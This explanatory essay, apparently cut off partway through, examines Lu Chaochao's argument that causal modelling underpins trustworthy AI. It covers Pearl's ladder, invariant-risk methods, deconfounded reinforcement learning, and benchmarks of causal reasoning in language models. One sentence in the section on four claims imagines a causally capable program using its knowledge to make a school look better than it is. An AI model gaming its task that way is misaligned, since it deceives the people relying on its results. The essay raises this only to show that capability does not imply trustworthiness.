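# Lu Chaochao's argument that causality is the foundation of trustworthy AI

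## Who is Lu Chaochao, and what does Lu claim for causality?

Lu Chaochao is a computer scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in China who works on machine learning and AI safety. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data how to make predictions, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Lu argues that most such programs learn only which things tend to occur together, and that a system people can rely on must also represent what causes what. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the mathematics used to study causal relations. Lu makes the case for causality in research papers, most of them written with others, and in a short statement on a personal homepage.

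### From face recognition to AI safety

Lu took a first degree in software engineering at Nanjing University and then an MPhil at the Chinese University of Hong Kong under Xiaoou Tang, the founder of the AI company SenseTime, according to SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a short biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. *Chaochao Lu*, an online bibliography of at least 57 papers from 2013 to 2025, begins with three early papers on face recognition. The third reported better-than-human results at telling whether two photographs show the same person. Face-recognition programs of this kind rely on statistical regularities in large collections of pictures, an approach Lu later found too narrow.

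Lu turned to causality during a PhD in Cambridge's Machine Learning Group, on a programme shared with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Zoubin Ghahramani and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato supervised Lu in Cambridge, with Carl Edward Rasmussen as adviser, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Michael Hirsch supervised Lu in Tübingen. The China Computer Federation (CCF) lists Schölkopf, Pearl and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio as the three leading representatives of the effort to bring causal reasoning into machine learning. In a student profile at the Max Planck Institute, Lu still presented causality as one approach among several, to be combined with deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and a family of flexible probability models. The first paper in the bibliography with a causal title dates from 2018.

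Lu's 2022 thesis, *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation*, belongs to a field that looks for causal variables in raw data such as photographs. Traditional causal methods need variables that someone could in principle change, such as a dose or a price, but changing one of the millions of pixels in a photograph is not meaningful. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Causal Representation Learning* explains, researchers therefore treat the pixels as the product of hidden variables, and try to recover those variables and the causal relations between them. Lu applied this idea to programs that predict, to programs that learn to act by imitation or reward, and to adapting such programs to a new setting from a few samples.

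By April 2025 Lu was Lead of Safe AI at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory tests language models for agreement with human values, resistance to attack, and dangers ranging from toxic text to help with weapons of mass destruction, according to *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Lu's papers changed accordingly, and from 2024 on they include several tests of causal reasoning in AI models, reports on the risks of the most advanced systems, and a proposed roadmap to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

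### The statement on the homepage

Lu's homepage makes the case for causality under the heading "Towards Causal Machine Learning". Machine learning tries to predict future observations by automatically finding dependencies in data. Most methods build on statistics, which Lu thinks "significantly limits their applicability". Researchers can also look for the causal structures underneath the statistical dependencies. Lu writes that causal models are more robust when real-world data change, so causality can play "a pivotal role" in some of the field's hard open problems, such as explainability and generalisability (performing well beyond the training data). Lu concludes that algorithms that learn and reason causally can predict better, and will even contribute "an indispensable part" of AGI.

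The statement first claims that causality is pivotal for *some* problems, which leaves plenty of room for other tools. It then makes the bolder claim that causality is indispensable for AGI. This implies that nobody will reach AGI without it, though not that causality alone is enough. Lu also leaves open how an algorithm would gain the ability to reason causally. Its designers might build a causal model into it, or it might pick up the ability as a by-product of training on enormous amounts of text. In the second case, causal reasoning could be indispensable even if research on causal *modelling* turned out to be optional.

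Lu does not mention safety or control in the statement. Calling causality the "foundation" of trustworthy AI summarizes both the homepage and Lu's later, co-authored work on safety, and it is a stronger claim than any Lu makes on the homepage.

Others have made similar arguments. When the Chinese science community Swarma Club announced a reading group on causality in 2020, its organisers described most AI systems as mere curve fitting and named robustness, explainability and the inability to understand cause and effect as the three main difficulties. The Chinese survey *Overview of the Frontier Progress of Causal Machine Learning* attributes similar problems, as well as problems with fairness, to methods that focus on correlation and ignore causality. In the HKUST talk *Causal AI for Transferable, Interpretable, and Controllable Machine Learning* (2026), Lingjing Kong of Carnegie Mellon University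 made a closely related case, arguing that the failings of today's large models are not only a matter of size. Agreement among people who study causality is weak evidence that causality is what AI lacks. But it does mean that Lu's position depends on the success of a wider research programme, and that much of the evidence for and against it comes from other people's work.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

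Pearl arranges questions into three rungs of a "ladder of causation". The lowest rung, association, covers which things tend to occur together. The middle rung, intervention, covers what happens if somebody acts. The top rung, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened if things had gone otherwise. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a large test of causal reasoning on which Lu was the corresponding author, explains the rungs using the example of a student revising for an exam. With some invented numbers, the same example can illustrate most of the theory.

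Suppose a school finds that students who revise every day average 76 marks and the others average 54. This is an association, and it is enough for guessing a student's mark from their habits. It concerns P(Y = y | X = x), the probability of a mark y among students we *see* revising at rate x.

A student wondering whether to start revising daily has a different question and can't answer it from the gap of 22 marks. Students who like the subject probably revise more, but they would also score higher than others even without revising, because they listen in class. Interest in the subject influences both the supposed cause, revision, and the supposed effect, marks, which makes it a *confounder*. Separating its influence from that of revision requires an account of how each quantity comes about.

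A *structural causal model* is such an account. Chen and colleagues give Pearl's formal definition, which has four ingredients: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V that the model explains; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function has the form

v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the direct causes of the variable (its "parents") and u_i for its background factors, or noise. Drawn as a graph, the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the school, the model might be this:

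- *Interest* is 1 for half of the students and 0 for the other half, for reasons outside the model.
- *Revision* is 1 (daily) for 80% of the interested students and for 20% of the uninterested ones, and 0 for everybody else.
- *Score* = 50 + 10 × revision + 20 × interest + luck, where luck averages out to zero.

The model reproduces the school's records. Of the daily revisers, 80% are interested, so they average 50 + 10 + 16 = 76. Of the rest, only 20% are interested, so they average 50 + 4 = 54.

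Now let the head teacher make everyone revise daily. In the model this means striking out the second line and writing "revision = 1" in its place, while the other lines stay as they are. The order does not make anyone more interested, so interest remains at one half and the average is 50 + 10 + 10 = 70. If the head teacher forbids daily revision instead, the average is 60. Revision is worth 10 marks, and the remaining 12 marks of the original gap came from the confounder. Pearl's notation marks the difference with a "do-operator": P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone *sets* X to x. With z for the student's interest, the two quantities are

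seeing: P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

setting: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Only the last term differs. Observing that a student revises daily gives evidence about the student's interest, but making the student revise daily gives none.

Counterfactuals concern a particular case that has already happened. Take an interested student who revised daily and scored 85, and who wonders what the mark would have been after going to parties instead. The equation predicts 80 for such a student, so luck must have added 5. Keep the interest and the luck, set revision to 0, and the answer is 50 + 20 + 5 = 75. That is well above the average of 60 for a school without daily revision, because the question is about this student and this exam. Working it out took the equations themselves as well as the averages, which is why Chen and colleagues say that counterfactual reasoning requires a structural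 causal model. (They also add a "rung 0" below Pearl's three, for discovering whether revision and marks have any causal connection in the first place.)

If the school had never recorded interest, a rival model in which revision by itself adds all 22 marks would fit the records just as well. Choosing between the two models would require an experiment, such as deciding at random who revises, or knowledge from outside the data. A causal model is more useful than a table of correlations because it contains this extra information. A teacher can quickly sketch the causal graph for an exam, but nobody can do that for a collection of photographs or the text of the internet, so Lu's thesis rests on assumptions about the underlying causal graph and about how conditions change.

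Pearl has used the ladder both to classify questions and to criticize AI. By CCF's account, Pearl places current machine learning on the first rung and holds that "strong" AI will need the other two. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, the philosophers Wu and Yu argue that the abilities of models such as GPT-4 have refuted this criticism, since these models display causal abilities that the ladder seemed to rule out. Wu and Yu do not conclude that structural causal models have lost their value, and they still think it worthwhile to equip artificial agents with an engine for causal inference. Their objection weakens Lu's premise more than Lu's proposal, because knowing that a method builds on statistics is no longer enough to determine what the resulting system can do, and one has to test the system.

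### Four claims that need separate evidence

Lu claims several benefits for causality, and support for one is not support for the others. The best-documented claim in Lu's own writing, which Lu makes both in the thesis and on the homepage, is that causal modelling makes AI more *robust*. For example, a program might predict exam marks from visits to the library because students at one school happen to revise there. Its predictions would fail at a school where everybody revises at home. A program that relies on revision and interest, the direct causes of the mark, is more likely to predict well at the second school, provided that those causes work the same way in both.

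The homepage's word "explainability" covers a second claim, that causal models make AI more interpretable. A model with a line for revision and a line for interest gives a teacher a reason for each prediction, which the teacher can dispute. This helps only if the variables mean something to people, which is hardly guaranteed when a program has extracted them from pixels. Researchers can also study the AI system itself causally, by changing one of its internal components and watching what happens to its behaviour. This is easy to confuse with the first idea, but it does not require the system to contain a causal model of the world. Both ideas appear in work that Lu has signed, but evidence that one is useful is little evidence that the other is.

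The claim that causality makes AI more *controllable* comes from the joint papers. Chen and colleagues discuss scientists' control of nature, writing that causal reasoning enables scientists to "explain, predict, and control natural phenomena". Human control of AI appears in *Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 roadmap by Yang, Lu and colleagues named after the principle that AI safety and capability should advance at the same rate. They want human operators to be able to monitor future systems' reasoning as it happens and modify it where necessary. This relates to the ladder because an operator who modifies a system's reasoning is intervening, and needs to know what the intervention will do.

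The last claim is that all this makes AI more *trustworthy*. Yang and colleagues mostly use the word for safety in a broad sense. Where they separate the two, safety means assurance of correct behaviour, and trustworthiness means the user's confidence in the system's decisions. The distinction matters because people can be confident in a system that does not deserve it. Even in the broad sense, trustworthiness does not follow automatically from the other three properties. A program with an accurate causal model of the school can predict which changes will raise marks, and it can make those changes just as effectively if its task is to make the school look better than it is.

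## Why would learning causes make an AI system more robust?

Suppose a program learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. It can score well by ignoring the animals and labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on a cow at the beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this thought experiment to explain why statistical learning fails, and Lu has used it since. The link between cows and pasture is a *spurious correlation*, meaning it helps prediction in the training data but can vanish when conditions change, while a cow's shape stays the same in a field or on a beach.

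The same problem occurs with real pictures. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), researchers strengthened the link between vehicle colour and type in a program's training pictures from 0.75 to 0.9. Its accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% in similarly biased pictures but fell by 21% in unbiased ones.

### Stability at a price in accuracy

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapt a small model from Arjovsky's paper that shows what a program gains and loses by relying on causes. Their "Model 1" has three quantities:

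X1 = noise with variance v1

Y = X1 + noise with variance v2

X2 = Y + noise with variance v3

(They describe the noise by standard deviations, but their formulas only work with variances.) X1 might be a student's revision, Y the exam mark and X2 how cheerful the student looks on results day, each measured from its average. The task is to predict Y. Cheerfulness does not cause the mark, but an effect can be an excellent clue to its cause. The best weighted sum of the two is

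Ŷ = v3/(v2 + v3) · X1 + v2/(v2 + v3) · X2

With v2 = 1 and v3 = 0.1, the weights are about 0.09 on revision and 0.91 on cheerfulness, and the average squared error is 0.09. Predicting from revision alone gives an error of 1, eleven times as large, so accurate predictions at this school require taking cheerfulness into account.

Now take both rules to other schools without refitting them. Only v3, the noise in cheerfulness, differs between the schools.

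| v3 at the new school | Error using both variables | Error using X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 (as in training) | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1 |

The causal rule is better only once v3 exceeds about 1.2, but the other rule's error grows without limit as v3 rises further. Causal prediction therefore protects against large changes in conditions, but it's a poor choice for somebody who expects conditions to stay much as they are. It also protects only where revision still works in the same way.

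Only testing can show how often relying on causes helps in practice. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves that a predictor using only direct causes does best in the worst case. But in the same study's tests, a version using all the variables did even better, presumably because the changes between those sets of patients were less severe than the worst case.

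### Finding the causes in a photograph

In Model 1, somebody has already separated the cause from the effect, but a photograph is just a set of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues solve this by collecting data in several *environments*, each with its own conditions. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another, the difference shows that pasture is an unreliable sign of a cow. The usual practice of mixing all the pictures together destroys this information.

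Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Together they form an *invariant predictor* if the same w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment. In Model 1, keeping only X1 and multiplying it by 1 meets this definition. Keeping X2 does not, because its best weight changes with v3. A representation that discards all the input would also qualify, so IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training error. This search is hard, so in practice IRM approximates it by adding a penalty to the training error when w is not the best classifier in some environment. Arjovsky and colleagues could guarantee success in new environments only for linear predictors, which are too simple for photographs.

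Lu and colleagues set out to extend the guarantee to non-linear predictors. Their method, iCaRL (short for invariant Causal Representation Learning), has three steps:

1. *Recover the hidden variables.* A neural network compresses each picture into a few hidden variables and tries to rebuild the picture from them. Many different sets of variables would do this equally well, so the network also receives the label and the environment. The way the variables shift with these two narrows the choice, ideally to the true variables, give or take their order and a simple transformation of each.
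2. *Find the direct causes of the target.* Two causes of the same effect become more dependent once the effect is known. Talent and effort may be unrelated among students in general, but among those who scored exactly 70, the less talented must have worked harder. The program tests every pair of hidden variables for this pattern.
3. *Train a predictor on the causes alone.* Given a new picture, the program searches for the hidden values that would best reproduce it, and passes only the causes to the predictor.

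Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the result generalises as well as possible to all environments, provided that several assumptions hold. In every environment, the target must depend on its direct causes in the same way, and the hidden variables must produce the pictures in the same way. The causal graph must have no loops, and there must be no unobserved confounders. The hidden variables must also follow a broad family of probability distributions (the general exponential family) and shift enough between different combinations of label and environment.

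This last condition requires more combinations than there are parameters. Each hidden variable contributes at least two parameters, so ten hidden variables require at least 21 combinations. Two of the paper's main experiments use ten hidden variables but only two labels and two training environments, which makes four combinations, so the theorem can't explain whatever success iCaRL has there.

In those two experiments, Lu and colleagues coloured grey pictures of handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. They also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pictures, so a program relying on shape can score at most 75%. Another experiment used VLCS, a set of 10,729 ordinary photographs from four collections, and tested each program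 on a collection it had not seen. Two further sets of experiments used artificial data. One used data from Model 1 after a linear or non-linear transformation. In the other, the target had two causes, and the researchers tested only the first step, which recovered the hidden variables where three rival methods failed. "Ordinary training" here means minimising the average error on all the training data together.

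| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, linear (squared error) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Model 1, non-linear (squared error) | 220.79 | 149.60 | 28.16 |
| Coloured MNIST (accuracy, %) | 10.45 | 62.75 | 68.75 |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST (accuracy, %) | 22.46 | 55.25 | 73.61 |
| VLCS (accuracy, %) | 77.4 | 78.1 | 81.8 |

On coloured pictures of clothes, iCaRL came within about a point of a program trained on grey pictures, which had no colour to mislead it. With coloured digits, altering a hidden variable that iCaRL had classed as a cause changed the rebuilt digit's shape but not its colour, while altering one it had classed as a non-cause changed only the colour.

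The results on Model 1 are weaker. The target has a variance of 1, so a program that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. iCaRL did no better than that in the linear case. In the non-linear case it did much worse, though the methods it was compared with did worse still. The linear case was also an odd test of the theory, because Lu and colleagues had set v2 to zero. This makes Y identical to X1, so using X2 could not reduce the error in ordinary training.

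### The Agnostic Hypothesis

It may seem strange to call an animal's shape a *cause* of the label "cow". Researchers disagree about which way the arrow points. On one view the label comes first, because somebody writing a 7 has the number in mind before drawing it. On the other view the picture comes first, because the person labelling it looks at it and then decides. Lu proposed a third answer in two blog posts in 2020, and Lu and colleagues develop it at the end of their paper. The *Agnostic Hypothesis* is that hidden causal factors, which they call "Nature Variables", influence both the picture and the label:

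picture ← Nature Variables → label

A program that recovered these variables would have what it needs to predict the label under new conditions. Lu and colleagues add that knowing how the variables influence one another would make the program's behaviour easier to interpret. They believe that several views of the same thing, such as altered copies of a photograph, help to identify the variables. They extend the idea to all of machine learning and trace it to Plato's theory of Forms.

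The hypothesis is plausible as a description of photographs, but it is hard to see what observation would count against it. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the variables from data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that existing proofs rest on strict assumptions, and they leave a general theory to future work.

### Learning to act from past records

Confounders are a particular danger for a program that acts on what it has learnt. Suppose it learns from hospital records which treatment to recommend. Doctors chose the treatments in those records partly for reasons that also affected recovery, so the old success rates can mislead, as the gap between revisers and other students did.

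*Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) addresses this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring high rewards. Its example is kidney stones. Treatment A works better for both large and small stones, yet it looks worse overall because doctors tend to give it to patients with large stones, who recover less often whatever the treatment. Stone size is a confounder, and the records may not mention it.

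The method first fits a model to sequences of observations, actions and rewards. The model contains a changing hidden state z and a hidden factor u that stays fixed throughout a sequence, as a patient's wealth might during treatment. It then works out the reward r for an action a as

P(r | z, do(a)) = ∫ P(r | z, a, u) P(u) du

which is the formula for *setting* revision in the school example, with u in place of the student's interest. The fitted model then serves as a simulator in which a standard learning algorithm practises.

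The researchers had no medical data with a known confounder, so they added a confounder to three existing test problems. Two were simple control tasks from OpenAI's Gym toolkit, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, and the third involved rotating MNIST digits. They describe the hidden factor as wealth. In their setup, 80% of "patients" are poor, and the better treatment is expensive, with 24% of the poor and 77% of the rich receiving it. From the probabilities they list, the recorded cases show a good outcome for 84.1% of patients given the better treatment and 85.7% of those given the worse one. After adjusting for wealth, the better treatment has the higher rate, 89.0% compared with 83.4%.

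Models that included the hidden confounder reconstructed the pictures more sharply. On the digits and the cart, they also sorted the examples into two clear groups without being given the number of groups. On the pendulum, Lu and colleagues' algorithm earned much higher rewards over 100 test episodes than two versions that ignored the confounder, both of which chose the wrong kind of action more than half the time.

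This shows that the adjustment can work when the model's assumptions hold. But the researchers designed the confounder themselves, and for the pendulum comparison they set the model up with the knowledge that the confounder had two values. They also concede that their fitting technique is not guaranteed in general to find the true hidden factor. They planned to work with hospitals next.

### Causal methods against ordinary training

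Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) soon raised a mathematical objection to IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study data in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and others, such as the background, vary with the environment. They assume unlimited samples from each environment, so any failure is due to the method and not to a lack of samples. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise it relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even beat the right one on the training data. A photograph may have thousands of varying features, but few datasets have more than a handful of environments.

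The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor for it that satisfies IRM's practical version almost perfectly and behaves almost exactly like the right predictor in training. In sufficiently different environments, however, it behaves like a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy falls almost to zero if the correlations reverse.

Lu and colleagues cite this work, and their method, iCaRL, avoids IRM's search by identifying the causes first and then training the predictor. But this requires assumptions about the hidden variables, and like IRM, iCaRL needs a great variety of training conditions.

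*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, raised a second objection. They suspected that researchers had been comparing new methods with carelessly tuned ordinary training. They ran the same tests on nine methods across seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. In unseen environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%, and no method beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point.

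Even on Coloured MNIST, which IRM's inventors had designed to show its value, IRM scored 51.8% against 52.0%. These figures average over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. IRM did pull ahead, by 70.2% to 58.5%, when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment, but such data is not available for an environment that is really new.

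One reply is that in all of the datasets except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels, so a method that guards against spurious correlations has little to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves say that their results do not refute earlier work, and that every method rests on an untestable assumption about what stays the same. Lu and colleagues followed the same procedure, and iCaRL scored 81.8% on VLCS, 4.4 points above ordinary training. This is a more direct reply, but it covers only one of the seven datasets.

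Results on newer benchmarks are mixed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods again only match ordinary training on WILDS, a harder collection of datasets, but that its own causally motivated method beat ordinary training on almost every dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), some specialised methods did worse than ordinary training on tests built around spurious correlations. The study's own method gained 38.9 points on one test and 49.5 on another, but it learned from a few unlabelled pictures from the new environment.

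Lu's diagnosis that AI systems rely on spurious correlations has held up better than the early causal remedies. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models that handle pictures and text on questions where spurious correlations tend to cause errors, and the best model scored 37.9%. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found a similar shortcut in reward models, which developers use to score the answers of other AI systems. Reward models meant to judge pictures and text together had learned to rely on the text alone. Correcting this raised their average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%.

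### Must a robust system know the causes?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind ask what any robust agent must know, however it acquired its skill, rather than proposing a method. Their agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its *regret* is how far its expected score falls below the best possible. They then imagine changing the world by intervening on its variables, singly or in random mixtures, and telling the agent each time what has changed.

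They prove that if the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the true causal graph and its probabilities, for every variable that affects the score. The proof relies on the points where the best decision switches from one option to another as the proportions in a mixture of two interventions vary. These points depend on the probabilities in the causal model, so enough of them determine the whole model, except in some finely tuned cases. If the agent has a little regret, its decisions yield an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any such change.

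In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do the same.

This is the best theoretical support for Lu's view that robustness needs causal knowledge. It also implies that if the training data fit two causal graphs equally well, as the school's records could, no algorithm can prepare an agent for every change without further experiments, environments or assumptions.

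The theorem gives less support to Lu's argument about method, because it applies "regardless of how the agent is trained". A network might acquire causal knowledge from ordinary training, or from the later training on examples and rewards that language models receive, without anyone building a causal model into it. The network also doesn't need to contain anything that looks like a causal graph, because "learning a causal model" here means only that the agent's decisions carry the same information as such a model.

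The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and no existing system comes close to that. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. This fits the finding that ordinary training keeps up with causal methods on benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wonder whether ordinary training is as good as it gets or "simply as bad as every other alternative". The theorem does not cover decisions that affect the world they are scored on, so it applies to diagnosing patients but not to treating them, the subject of Lu's 2018 paper. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that can pursue many different goals, except those that look only one step ahead.

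Building a causal model into an AI system still has practical advantages. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives a planning program an explicit causal model and treats changes in the world as interventions on it. The program can then evaluate a plan under a specified change before the change happens, and when the change is unknown, it can weigh the possibilities as it proceeds. If a network has instead learned about causes through training, people first have to find out what it has learned.

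## Do language models reason causally, and can causal tests show what they rely on?

Researchers can find out what a network has learned about causes by asking it causal questions and grading the answers. They can learn what those answers depend on by experimenting on the network itself.

### Asking causal questions

The example of the revising student comes from CaLM (Causal evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark by Chen and colleagues with 126,334 causal questions in English and Chinese. They tested 28 models with nine styles of prompt. The questions cover 46 tasks on four rungs, Pearl's three and causal discovery below them. The newest models tested date from 2023, so the scores are out of date.

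One question says that Tom fainted on a mountain and had swelling and redness on one arm, then asks whether there is a causal relationship between the two events. A model answered yes, explaining that dehydration and heat exhaustion made Tom faint, which led to the swelling. The official answer is no. An insect sting, for example, might have caused both. Chen and colleagues call the model's error *causal hallucination*, meaning that it mistakes correlation for causation.

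GPT-4 was the strongest model overall. These are some of its scores:

| Rung | Task | Average over nine prompts (%) | Best prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Say which of two events caused the other | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| Association | Judge how two causes of a known effect are related | 67.9 | 90.5 |
| Intervention | Choose which variables to adjust for | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| Intervention | Calculate the average effect of an action | 54.8 | 92.8 |
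| Counterfactual | Answer everyday "what if" questions | 76.9 | 83.2 |
| Counterfactual | Calculate the effect on those who received a treatment | 40.9 | 89.9 |
| Counterfactual | Calculate whether an outcome needed its cause | 14.5 | 50.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models do worse on higher rungs. Fifteen of the 28 models beat random guessing on discovery, and fewer did on the upper rungs. But the rungs differ in more than causal difficulty. All of CaLM's probability calculations are on the top two rungs, and no model averaged more than 30% on them. GPT-4 did well on everyday counterfactuals, which need no arithmetic. On five of the seven tasks in the table, including all three calculations, its best prompt contained examples worked out step by step. A model that can tell seeing from doing may therefore score low because it does not know the formula or cannot do the calculation.

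The errors suggest that many of the models barely understood the questions. Of the 28 models, 26 tended to give the same answer to different questions. When a prompt challenged their answers, models were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

### Training a model to answer them

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, tried to teach the missing skill through post-training, the further training that a language model receives after learning to predict text. They built a dataset called CauGym from seven of CaLM's calculation tasks. A program draws a random causal graph with ten variables and gives them names. Some graphs make sense, some connect real concepts at random, and others use meaningless four-letter names. Each variable X is either 0 or 1, with

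P(X = 1 | parents) = sigmoid(b + Σ w_i · parent_i)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and the program picks b and the weights w_i at random. Sampling from this structural causal model supplies the probabilities for a question. Standard software then works out which variables need adjusting for, so the program can also produce the correct answer.

The researchers started with a model of 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and briefly trained it on worked solutions (the "cold start"). They then compared five ways of continuing:

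- *SFT* (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to imitate more worked solutions.
- *DPO* and *KTO* use a fixed collection of good and bad solutions. DPO compares them in pairs, while KTO treats each one separately.
- *PPO* and *GRPO* are forms of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for a correct, properly formatted answer.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Cold start | SFT | DPO | KTO | PPO | GRPO |
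|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM, seven calculation tasks | 51.0 | 70.2 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Confounder that must be adjusted for | 39.2 | 53.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| Two useless facts added | 50.1 | 66.3 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 88.9 | 92.0 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.3 | 56.6 | 78.2 | 86.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% on the CaLM tasks. That model dates from 2025 and is no longer a leading one, so the gap is weak evidence about today's best models. The comparison was also uneven, because Chen, Chen and Lu used CaLM's method of constructing questions to make their training data. Their model had therefore trained on this type of question, and o3 had not. The cold start alone raised their model's score on one task, calculating whether an outcome needed its cause, from 1.4% to 78.8%. Such a large gain from a small amount of training suggests that the model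 had mainly lacked the right formula or format.

An example that the researchers print from CauGym suggests another advantage of practice. In an imaginary world, "appearance" has a 0.4358 probability of being high when traffic congestion is low, and a 0.0511 probability when congestion is high. Nothing confounds the two. The question is whether, where congestion was low, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. In plain English the answer is no, since the probability would have dropped to 0.0511. The answer key gives "yes" and an effect of 0.3847, because its formula subtracts the second probability from the first. If the test questions follow the same convention, a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong until it has been shown the convention. This might help explain why o3 scored only 30% on this type of question and the GRPO model 90%.

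The variations on the test are better evidence of skill. The models trained with PPO and GRPO still averaged 85.7% when another model reworded the questions, and 89.6% when the researchers removed the line naming the type of calculation. Without that line, the SFT model's score fell from 70.2% to 39.5%, so it had learned through imitation to rely on a cue that happened to accompany the training questions. Lu attributes this weakness to statistical learning, yet reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions largely avoided it.

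These are still fairly small changes in conditions, because the questions all concern the same kind of invented world. The researchers also did not test the model on any type of causal question it had not practised. Its average score on three mathematics tests barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, so the training neither harmed its mathematics nor brought a broader gain. Chen, Chen and Lu say that they did not intend to produce a general-purpose system for causal inference.

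### Causal parrots

PPO and GRPO, general methods that developers also use for other skills, raised the score on both interventions and counterfactuals, although nobody had built a structural causal model into the network. This evidence, from Lu's own group, makes it hard to contrast sharply systems that learn correlations with systems that reason about causes. It fits Wu and Yu's view that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that structural causal models still have value. Here, they generated the questions and determined the correct answers.

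The experiment provides less evidence about robustness. Each CauGym question states the causal graph, so the model never has to discover it, whereas finding the causes was the hard part with photographs.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) raises an older objection to treating correct answers as causal reasoning. It starts from a theorem that observations cannot settle causal questions without added causal assumptions. A language model's training text is a collection of observations, but the paper argues that the model can still answer causal questions because the text already contains other people's causal conclusions. For example, a model can learn from Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature, without taking measurements in many places as a scientist might.

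Zečević and colleagues describe this with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables can themselves be causal facts about other models. Text generated in such a world contains correlations between causal facts, and a language model can learn these as it learns any other correlation. It then repeats, like a parrot, what people have written about causes, both true and false, which would explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

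They present this as a conjecture, but they also state flatly that language models "cannot be causal". That claim is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it can supply the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. The useful difference between a parrot and a reasoner is then how far each can go beyond its training text.

CauGym uses invented names and numbers, so a model has few memorised facts to repeat. The trained model may have memorised procedures instead, but it could often choose a procedure without being told which to use, and notice when information was missing. The language models described as parrots in 2023 had not been shown to do this much. A new type of causal question would be a harder test of whether the model understands why the procedures work.

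### Experimenting on a model that looks at pictures

A correct answer does not show what produced it, even if the model writes out its reasoning. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study with Lu as corresponding author, looks at models that answer questions about pictures. These models can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture, and the study examines whether they use what the tool returns.

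Their causal graph has three routes to the answer:

picture and question → answer

tool call → enlarged crop → answer

tool call → answer

The middle route is the intended one. The last route is a shortcut, in which zooming in makes the model more confident regardless of what the crop contains.

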